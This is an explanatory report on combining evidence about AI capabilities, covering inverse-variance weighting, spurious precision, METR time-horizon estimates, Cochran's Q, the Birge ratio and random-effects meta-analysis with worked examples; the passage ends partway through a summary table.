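# Combining evidence about AI capabilities without understating the uncertainty

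## What is combined, and how a weighted average works

Evidence synthesis means drawing one conclusion from several pieces of evidence that differ in method and quality. Its most developed form is meta-analysis in medicine, in which statisticians pool the results of many trials of one treatment. People who want to know how capable artificial intelligence (AI) is, how fast it is improving or how dangerous it may become have a similar task, but they have to combine less uniform evidence, namely trend lines, test results and expert forecasts. In this report, a source is any study, test result, trend estimate or forecaster that supplies an estimate, and a synthesis is the single estimate or distribution that results from combining several sources.

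The standard way to pool numbers gives the most weight to the sources that report the smallest margins of error. No other weighting does better if certain conditions hold, but if they don't, the combined estimate can look far more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Three kinds of source

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure it uses, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. One task in the paper is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. METR first calculated a time horizon of the same length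 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, so the model should succeed at about half of its attempts on tasks of this length.

A model that succeeds half the time on average can have very uneven results across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, not how long a model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

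To measure horizons, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals and ran each AI model about eight times on each of 170 tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when its argument is zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of success on a task with t = h. The researchers then plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time of the best models' time horizon. For 2019 to early 2025, the estimate was 207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days.

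An evaluation score is narrower than a trend because it is the result of one model on one set of tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a margin of 170 to 729. The margin comes from the bootstrap, a procedure in which analysts randomly redraw the tasks and the model's attempts many times, recompute the result each time and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. An earlier, smaller set of tasks had put the same model at 289 minutes, with a margin of 110 to 1,268. Such margins should be taken literally. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) stressed that the note's author had no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Newer models have strained the test further, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with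 its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Expert forecasts involve no test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use, was 2116. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. Estimates of risk, such as the probability of a catastrophe by a given year, are forecasts of the same kind. These forecasts have no test tasks to resample, so their margin of error has to come from the probabilities that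 each expert states or from the spread of opinion among experts.

Before anyone can average such different kinds of evidence, they have to express them as the same quantity. Extending a trend line turns it into a dated forecast. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that theirs would reach tasks of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That forecast could be averaged with others for the same milestone, but not with the survey's 2047, which is the answer to a different question.

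### Who combines the evidence, and for which decisions

Governments commission some of these syntheses. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It presents published research alongside scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its readers are policymakers, who risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they delay.

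Sarma and colleagues compare expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project from growth in computing power, but they endorse no single date. They advise decision-makers to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Trend estimates also affect politics directly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. They also point out that the chart shows statistical estimates, whereas Moore's law describes something engineers can count.

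A case from November 2026 shows why the margin of error matters. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the difference. METR investigated and found progress at about twice the earlier pace, and Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around METR's figure. Because that range extends well below and above two, it leaves open whether progress had reached the required speed.

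That estimate was itself a difficult synthesis of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. People weigh evidence like this largely by judgement. With a formula, readers can inspect the assumptions, and a reader who trusts a tight trend line over a vague survey is already applying a rough version of it.

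### Standard error, coverage and calibration

An estimate is a best guess, calculated from data, at a true value that nobody can observe directly. Its standard error is the typical size of the error to expect if the method's assumptions hold. When errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Dividing the interval's width by 3.92 (twice 1.96) therefore gives the standard error. METR's interval of 166 to 240 days is 74 days wide, which gives a standard error of about 19 days. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is lopsided, extending 150 minutes below the estimate and 409 above. Analysts usually take logarithms of such figures before combining them, because the two sides are nearly equal on that scale.

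The statistical interval is reliable only if the method's assumptions hold. In a summary for general readers, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives a much wider range of one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of three to twelve months. This range reflects METR's judgement about choices, such as which tasks to include, that the statistical interval does not fully capture.

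A method's coverage is how often, over many uses, its intervals contain the true value. For 95% intervals, coverage should be 95%. If an analyst reports standard errors that are half as large as they should be, the intervals labeled "95%" will contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

Calibration is the matching idea for probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which Sarma and colleagues note are lacking for human-level AI. Intervals are overconfident if they contain the truth less often than their stated rate, and probabilities are overconfident if they are more extreme than the forecaster's record supports.

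### The formula and its three assumptions

Inverse-variance weighting is averaging in which each source counts in proportion to one over its squared standard error. (The squared standard error is the variance, hence the name.) Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, a review of methods for medical meta-analysis, give the formulas. If source i reports the estimate yᵢ with standard error sᵢ, then:

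weight of source i: wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

weighted mean: m = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

standard error of the mean: s = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂ + … )

A short derivation for two sources shows why these weights are the best. Give the first source a share a of the total weight and the second the remaining 1 − a. If both sources aim at the same true value, any choice of a gives an average that is right in the long run, so the only question is which choice gives the smallest error. When the two errors are independent, the variance of the average is

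a²s₁² + (1 − a)²s₂²

This expression is smallest when a / (1 − a) = s₂² / s₁², that is, when the weights are proportional to 1/s₁² and 1/s₂². The same argument works for any number of sources. If the errors are also normally distributed, no unbiased method of combining the estimates, weighted average or not, has a smaller standard error.

The derivation used three assumptions. The first is that all the sources estimate the same quantity; otherwise there is no single true value for the average to estimate. The second is that their stated errors are correct, since the formula uses s₁ and s₂ as reported. The third is that their errors are independent; otherwise the variance would include another term for how much the sources tend to be wrong together. Meta-analysts know that the second assumption is a convenience. Veroniki and colleagues observe that the standard approach treats each study's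 variance as fixed and known, although researchers have to estimate it from the data.

### Two sources that disagree

In an invented example, Source A estimates that AI time horizons double every 4 months, with a standard error of 0.2 months. Source B estimates 7 months, with a standard error of 1 month.

| | Doubling time (months) | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
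| Source A | 4 | 0.2 | 25 | 96% |
| Source B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Weighted mean | 4.1 | 0.2 | 26 | 100% |

The weighted mean is (25 × 4 + 1 × 7) / 26, or 4.1 months. Its standard error is 1/√26, just under 0.2 months, and the 95% interval runs from 3.7 to 4.5 months. A plain average of the two estimates is 5.5 months, with a standard error of 0.5 months, more than twice as large. If the three assumptions hold, the weighted mean is clearly the better estimate.

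Source B, which has the larger stated error, has little effect on the combined estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 9.0 months, and the combined interval lies entirely outside it. The difference grows quickly in a forecast. Over two years, the combined interval implies that time horizons will multiply by between 40 and 86, whereas source B's central estimate implies a factor of 11.

The three-month disagreement does not affect the width of the interval, because the standard error is calculated only from the stated errors. The interval would be just as narrow if source B had reported 4 months, the same as source A, or 40 months. With 40 months, the mean would be 5.4 and the interval 5.0 to 5.8, a range that neither source supports.

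If all the assumptions held, two sources with these standard errors would differ by three months or more only about three times in a thousand, so it is more likely that at least one assumption is wrong. The two sources may be measuring different things. For example, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a doubling time of 7 months since 2019 and possibly 4 months in 2024, and both figures could be right. Or source A's standard error of 0.2 may be spurious precision, meaning that the source is less accurate than the figure implies. A breach of independence is harder to notice because it tends to make the sources agree. Two trend estimates based on the same test tasks can match closely and share the same mistake, but the formula will treat them as separate confirmations. If any one of the three assumptions fails, the combined estimate can be overconfident.

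## What a source's margin of error leaves out

Any mistake in the standard errors used to compute a weighted mean carries over into the result. Most published standard errors measure only sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of tasks, patients or respondents. Researchers can calculate it from the spread of their data, and it shrinks as they collect more. They may also make errors of method, such as fitting the wrong kind of curve, choosing unrepresentative tasks or misjudging how long a task takes a person. An error of method can push every observation the same way, in which case the spread of the data doesn't reveal it and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. A stated margin is spuriously precise if it is smaller than both kinds of error together would justify.

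Suppose source A's standard error of 0.2 months in the earlier example covers only sampling error, and A's method adds an independent error of 0.98 months. The squares of independent errors add, so A's true standard error is √(0.2² + 0.98²), or 1 month, the same as source B's. If A's researchers now collect four times as much data, their sampling error halves and A's weight in the formula rises from 25 to 100, but its true standard error falls only to 0.99 months.

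The combined interval in that example ran from 3.7 to 4.5 months. Its real coverage follows from comparing its half-width with the true standard error of the weighted mean:

claimed standard error: 1 / √26 = 0.196

half-width of the claimed 95% interval: 1.96 × 0.196 = 0.384

true standard error: √((25/26)² × 1² + (1/26)² × 1²) = 0.962

half-width in true standard errors: 0.384 / 0.962 = 0.40

A normally distributed error stays within 0.40 standard errors of zero about 31% of the time, so the "95%" interval misses the true value about 69% of the time. The weighting also made the estimate less accurate. The weighted mean has a true standard error of 0.96 months, compared with 0.71 for a plain average of the two sources. A correct 95% interval around the plain average runs from 4.1 to 6.9 months.

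For a single source, coverage depends only on how far the stated standard error falls short:

| True standard error, as a multiple of the stated one | Real coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 81% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 16% |

### How researchers come to report too small an error

In a randomised trial, the design largely fixes the standard error. In observational research, where nobody assigns the treatment, calculating it is often a large part of the work. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that follows schoolchildren for several years to see how teachers affect their results. Two children in one class are not independent observations, so the researchers should group, or cluster, the data before they calculate the standard error. They could cluster by teacher,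 class, school, child or year, and each choice gives a different standard error. Some corrections are also too small in small and medium-sized samples.

None of this requires bad faith, but researchers may be tempted to seek statistically significant results, which are easier to publish. By convention, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Some researchers try one analysis after another until they get a significant result, a practice known as p-hacking. They can enlarge the estimate or shrink its standard error, and changing the control variables (the other influences that the analysis adjusts for) may do both at once.

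Spurious precision unrelated to the size of the estimate makes a synthesis less efficient and its interval wrong, but it doesn't bias the mean. Bias appears when researchers shrink the stated error because the estimate was small. If they leave the estimates alone, an unweighted average is still right in the long run, but weighting by precision introduces bias because it favours the studies whose errors were shrunk the most. Corrections for publication bias can make this worse, because many of them extrapolate to the result that a perfectly precise study would have found and so rely even more on the stated errors.

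Irsova and colleagues propose a repair called MAIVE, for Meta-Analysis Instrumental Variable Estimator. An instrument, in this sense, is a variable that is closely related to the one in doubt but free of whatever corrupted it. They use sample size. In a standard regression, the variance of an estimate is proportional to one over the number of observations, and researchers usually find it harder to gather more data than to adjust a standard error. The method first fits a line across all the studies:

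reported variance of study i = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × (1 / Nᵢ) + residual

Here Nᵢ is the study's sample size, and ψ₀ and ψ₁ are constants estimated by the fit. The residual contains the variation that sample size doesn't explain, including the effects of p-hacking. The analyst then replaces the reported variances with the fitted ones. In an invented example, suppose the fitted line across many studies of AI trends were 0.1 + 90/N, and source A had 100 observations. Its reported variance is 0.04, but the line gives 1.0, so its standard error rises from 0.2 to 1 month and its weight drops from 25 to 1. Irsova and colleagues recommend a version that uses the fitted variances only to correct for publication bias and weights all studies equally.

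The tests of MAIVE used simulated literatures in which the true effect was known. In the more realistic of the two set-ups, each meta-analysis pooled 80 studies, and half of the researchers were willing to p-hack. If the correct analysis didn't give a positive and significant result, a willing researcher replaced the proper control variable with a weaker one, up to 50 times, and then started again with new data. As researchers gained more scope for shrinking their margins of error, the bias of all the standard methods, including those designed to correct the plain average, grew until it exceeded the bias of the plain average. MAIVE removed most of the bias, and did about as well as the usual methods when there was little spurious precision.

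The evidence from real research is weaker. For 15 topics in psychology, Irsova and colleagues compared meta-analyses with later preregistered replications by many laboratories. Eight of the meta-analyses met the conditions for using MAIVE, and in six of those it came closer to the replication than the same method without the adjustment. Across all 15, it was slightly further from the replications on average. In a second test, on 239 meta-analyses drawn mostly from economics, MAIVE gave an estimate closer to zero in about 71% of cases. That fits the theory, but the true effects are unknown, so the smaller estimates may not be more accurate.

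MAIVE needs a strong link between sample size and reported variance. It is relatively imprecise and works better in larger meta-analyses, so Irsova and colleagues recommend at least 30 estimates. If researchers choose their sample sizes according to the effect they expect, MAIVE may be no better than the usual methods. A synthesis about AI will seldom meet these conditions. It may have only a handful of sources, and a trend line, a test score and a survey have no common unit of sample size. MAIVE also can't use sample size to detect that a large test consists of the wrong tasks. A synthesis about AI can still apply the simpler finding that equal weights can work better than weights based on stated errors when nobody has checked those errors.

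### The record of physical measurement

Physicists have published error margins for well over a century, and later measurements have shown how good those margins were. In 1912, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops fall through air. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) reports that his result turned out 15 years later to be wrong by three standard deviations. The error came from a faulty value for the viscosity of air, so repeating the experiment with more drops would not have corrected it.

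Henrion and Fischhoff defined a surprise index, the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old value. If the stated errors were right and followed a normal curve, the index would be 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the index ranged from about 10% to 40% for physical constants.

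Judgement can make a margin of error too small, as happened with an estimate of the speed of light. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. Later measurements settled about 16 kilometres per second higher, four times Birge's standard deviation. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac traces part of the problem to an influential experiment with almost 3,000 readings. Birge had split the readings into a sharp peak of good observations and a flat spread of bad ones, and based the experiment's margin of 6 on the good ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, which would have put the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away. During the Second World War, engineers working on Oboe, a British radar system for guiding bombers, found that the official speed of light gave them systematic errors in distance,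 and that a higher value removed most of them.

The largest check, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017), covers medicine as well as physics. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined stated error, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two standard errors. If the stated errors were correct and the errors were normally distributed, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than twice the combined error, and fewer than one in a million by more than five times.

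| Field | Pairs more than 2 units apart | Pairs more than 5 units apart | Units needed to hold 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

The last column shows roughly how much larger every stated error would have to be for 95% of pairs to agree within their margins: about 1.8 times for the medical pairs and about 4.6 times for comparisons between laboratories. No single multiplier works for every percentage, though, because large disagreements are much more common than a widened normal curve would predict. Some were blunders, as when one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, plus or minus 0.82, when the true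 value was about 31. Others came from careful work. Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and took eight years to find the mistaken assumption about a piece of its equipment.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than spurious precision. Two medical trials may study different patients or define a side effect differently, so both can be right about different quantities. That explanation is much less plausible when laboratories measure the same sample or standard without knowing the expected answer, yet disagreements were most frequent in those comparisons. *Systematic errors in physical constants*, a 1961 article in *Physics Today*, said that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results nearly always differed by many times the error that either had calculated. The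 article suggested that a laboratory's tidiness was as good a guide to its real errors as its calculated margin.

Current international guidance for metrologists recommends an uncertainty budget, which lists each source of error separately so that others can check and revise it. Isaac notes that the guidance rejects adding a generous allowance for the unknown to every result, because nobody can justify the size of an arbitrary allowance.

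### Error bars on test scores

When an AI developer publishes a test score with an error bar, the simplest calculation uses only the number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 60% of 300 questions right has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.5 points. These figures assume that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool. Many tests break this assumption in the same way as the study of schoolchildren. Suppose the 300 questions consist of ten about each of 30 documents. A model that misunderstands a document will probably get several of its ten questions wrong, so the tenth answer adds less information than the first.

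If each document has m questions, and results for two questions about the same document have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the questions were unrelated. With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The standard error rises to 6.6 points and the 95% interval extends 13 points either way, as if the test had about 55 unrelated questions. An analyst can calculate this clustered standard error without knowing ρ. She subtracts the model's average score from its result on each question, adds up the differences within each document, squares the 30 totals and sums the squares. She then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the number of questions.

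Repeated attempts at one task are related too. METR's task set in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, and models usually made eight attempts at each. That gives more than 1,800 results per model, but far fewer independent ones. The tasks also belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, of one to 20 tasks each. METR therefore runs its bootstrap in three stages, drawing families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that 20 variations on one exercise can't dominate the result.

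Clustering corrects the calculation of sampling error, but the interval can still mislead if the test is flawed. Some tests contain broken questions or wrong answers in the answer key. METR points out that if such faults kept every model from scoring above 98%, the calculated time horizon at 99% reliability would be zero for all of them, however capable they were. A larger set of similarly flawed questions would produce the same wrong figure with a smaller margin of error.

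### The make-up of METR's intervals

In March 2026, METR published something close to an uncertainty budget for its time horizons. The intervals it reports for them account for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error. They leave out several other sources, whose size METR estimated by redoing the analysis in different ways. The table adds one item, on the conventions for timing people, from METR's January note.

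| Source of error | In the interval? | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the set contains | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
| Noise in the human times | No | About 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Using only unpublished tasks | No | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
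| Conventions for timing people | No | Could exceed a factor of 1.25 |

The shape of the curve METR fits to the results also affects the horizon estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon for the strongest models. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model, by changing its results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved.

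METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are rough. It estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher guesses the length, and 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower, but METR warns against relying on the figure. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

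The comparison with unpublished tasks tests whether a model has an advantage on tasks it could have seen in training. Excluding the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few optimisation tasks, which the model is generally good at, so METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

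A margin of error can also leave out mistakes in the analysis. Until March 2026, METR's code included an extra term that made every curve slightly too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Resampling could not have revealed the problem, because the same code processed every sample.

One objection to these intervals is that they are too wide to be useful, since the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was once more than eleven times the lower. METR largely concedes this for single models, writing in its January note that there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, but it defends the measure as a way to estimate a trend. Horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, so whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly changes the slope.

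The other objection is that the intervals leave out real error. METR replies that reasonable alternative analyses mostly give results within them. The arithmetic supports this for a single model. If an interval already extends by a factor of 2 either way, an independent error of a factor of 1.5 widens it only to a factor of 2.2. But the omitted errors in the table are not symmetrical. Most of the corrections lower the horizons of the newest models and leave older ones nearly unchanged, so the estimates for the newest models should probably be lower, and widening the intervals around the current estimates would not correct this.

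An error confined to the newest models also matters more for a short trend than for a long one. Suppose their true horizons are 30% below the measured ones, which is about half a doubling. Six years at one doubling every 207 days contain between ten and eleven doublings, and removing half of one changes the doubling time to about 218 days. One year at one doubling every 4 months contains only three, and the same correction changes the doubling time to 4.8 months, a shift four times the standard error of 0.2 months claimed in source A. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised the related concern that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the guesses used instead could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025.

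### Ranges that people give

A forecaster's range has no sampling error, so its width comes entirely from judgement. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that in studies with checkable answers, 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure of. Official forecasts have a similar record. In the 1980s, the US Department of Energy published low, middle and high projections of energy demand in 1990, but didn't say how likely demand was to stay between the low and high figures. On the generous assumption that these figures were one standard deviation either side of the middle projection, the curve that best describes the errors puts almost half of them beyond two standard deviations. Weather forecasters do much better, helped by rapid feedback on many similar forecasts.

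A group's forecasts can prove overconfident before anyone knows the outcome, which is useful because most forecasts about AI can't be scored for years. In November 2024, Carlini put about 30 questions to readers of his personal website in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). For half of them, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One of these questions was what share of human participants the best AI system would outperform in a major programming contest, and readers could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%. When Carlini (2025) published the responses in February 2025, he pointed out that at most half of the ranges for that question could be right, whatever happened, because many were narrow and did not overlap.

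Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions. Bad luck could make a group of careful forecasters all miss on one question, but it doesn't explain that pattern. The respondents were volunteers answering an informal quiz. The result describes the group, so some of them may have been well calibrated, and it doesn't show which of the narrow ranges were wrong.

Inverse-variance weighting would give more weight to the narrow ranges. When readers were asked how much the most valuable AI companies would be worth, some were 90% sure of a figure between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, the second range is 18 times as wide as the first. An analyst who accepted both ranges as stated would therefore give each narrow forecast about 325 times as much weight as the wide one.

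## When sources disagree by more than their stated errors

An analyst who combines published estimates can seldom check the methods behind each one to see whether its margin of error is too small, but she can compare the estimates with one another. If two sources differ by far more than their margins allow, either at least one margin is too small or the sources are measuring different things. Inverse-variance weighting doesn't account for this disagreement.

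Two methods use the disagreement between sources to widen the interval around the combined estimate. Physicists usually multiply every stated error by the same factor, whereas medical statisticians usually add the same extra variance to every source. The methods assume different reasons for the disagreement, and they can give noticeably different answers.

### Five estimates of one doubling time

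In an invented example, five sources estimate how many months AI time horizons take to double. Their standard errors are on the logarithmic scale, where 0.05 means roughly 5% in either direction. This scale suits doubling times because estimates of half and twice the true figure count as equally wrong.

| Estimate (months) | Standard error (log scale) | The source's own 95% interval | Share of weight | Contribution to Q |
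|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.05 | 3.2 to 3.9 | 54% | 18.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 3.2 to 5.1 | 9% | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.12 | 3.6 to 5.7 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 4.5 to 8.1 | 6% | 4.7 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 6.0 to 8.2 | 21% | 35.7 |

Inverse-variance weighting gives 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 4.04 to 4.66. Only one of the five estimates, 4.5 months, lies inside it. On the logarithmic scale, the interval is narrower than any single source's, although the estimates of 3.5 and 7 months are more than seven combined standard errors apart.

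### Cochran's Q and I²

The table's last column measures how far each source lies from the weighted mean, relative to its stated error. The total is Cochran's Q, named after the statistician William Cochran. With the weights wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and the weighted mean m from the earlier formula:

Q = w₁(y₁ − m)² + w₂(y₂ − m)² + …

If all k sources estimate the same quantity and their stated errors are correct and independent, Q averages k − 1, its degrees of freedom. One is subtracted because the mean comes from the same data. Five sources should therefore give a Q of about 4, and a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time. In the example Q is 59, and a value that large would occur about four times in a trillion.

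I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative

For the five sources, I² is (59.4 − 4) / 59.4, or 93%, meaning that the stated errors leave 93% of the variation among the estimates unexplained. I² depends on the stated errors as well as on how far apart the estimates are, so it doesn't measure the size of the disagreement, though people often read it that way. Doubling all five stated errors would lower I² to 73%, even though the estimates would still run from 3.5 to 7 months.

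Q can't detect a bias that all the sources share, because it shifts their estimates together. Q also often misses real disagreement when there are few sources, so a low Q in that case is weak evidence that they agree.

### Multiplying every error by the Birge ratio

Raymond Birge, whose margin for the speed of light later proved too small, proposed a correction for inconsistent measurements in 1932. The Birge ratio is

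R = √(Q / (k − 1))

Multiplying every stated error by R brings Q down to k − 1, the value expected of consistent sources. In the example, R is √(59.4 / 4), or 3.9. Because every error grows by the same factor, each source's share of the weight stays the same, and so does the mean of 4.3 months. The interval widens to 3.3–5.7 months.

This repair assumes that the doubling time has a single true value and that all five teams understated their errors by the same factor. It raises the standard error of the 3.5-month estimate from 0.05 to 0.19, and that of the 6-month estimate from 0.15 to 0.58. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, describe the ratio as a key part of the methods used by the Particle Data Group and CODATA's task group on fundamental constants, which both publish reference values for physicists.

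### Adding a between-source variance

Medical statisticians usually start from the idea that each source has a true value of its own, because trials differ in their patients, just as studies of AI progress differ in their tasks. In the random-effects model, source i's estimate is

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average of the true values, uᵢ is the gap between that average and source i's true value, and eᵢ is the ordinary error that the source reports. The gaps have variance τ², the between-source variance. The equation also fits sources that share one true value but have unreported errors, in which case uᵢ is source i's unreported error.

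Analysts must estimate τ² from the disagreement itself. The most common method, which Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published in 1986, starts from the excess of Q over its expected value:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ), or zero if that is negative

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the sources. In the example, τ² is (59.4 − 4) / (739.6 − 265.1), or 0.117, and τ is 0.34. A typical source's true value therefore differs from the average by a factor of about 1.4. The analyst then repeats the weighted average with the extra variance included:

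new weight of source i: wᵢ* = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

The new mean, m*, is 4.8 months. Its standard error, s* = 1 / √(Σwᵢ*), is 0.16, which gives an interval of 3.5 to 6.6 months.

The mean has moved because the weights are now almost equal. The sources' stated variances range from 0.0025 to 0.0225, and these differences matter little once 0.117 is added to each. The 3.5-month source drops from 54% of the weight to 22%, and the 6-month source rises from 6% to 18%. More data from the 3.5-month source would barely raise its weight. Halving its standard error would increase its share under plain weighting to 82%, but its share in the random-effects model would stay at 22% if τ² were unchanged.

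### Allowing for a small number of sources

The interval of 3.5 to 6.6 months treats τ² as a known number, although it comes from only five estimates. Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, and independently Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman, developed a correction that leaves the mean alone and changes the interval:

m* ± t × H × s*, where H² = Σwᵢ*(yᵢ − m*)² / (k − 1)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal curve, so for five sources it is 2.78 instead of 1.96. H is the Birge ratio recomputed with τ² in the weights, and it shows whether the added variance was too small or too large for the disagreement. In the example, H is 0.81, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate added slightly too much variance. The Hartung–Knapp interval is 3.4 to 6.9 months.

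H can come out low by chance, and the corrected interval may then be narrower than the uncorrected one. The usual safeguard is to replace any H below 1 with 1, which widens the interval in the example to 3.1 to 7.5 months. In *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, van Aert and Jackson (2019) consider that too cautious and suggest a lower floor of 1.96/t, just high enough that the corrected interval is never narrower than the uncorrected one. For five sources the floor is 0.71, which would leave the interval at 3.4 to 6.9 months.

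All these intervals are for an average. Someone who wants to know what another research team might find needs a prediction interval, which adds the spread among sources to the uncertainty of the mean:

m* ± t × √(τ² + s*²)

With the usual k − 2 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 16 months. Veroniki and colleagues prefer k − 1 for consistency with the Hartung–Knapp interval. Using k − 1 gives a range of 1.7 to 14 months. Both ranges are for the new source's true value, not its published estimate, which would also contain sampling error.

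| Method | Centre (months) | 95% interval | What the interval should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
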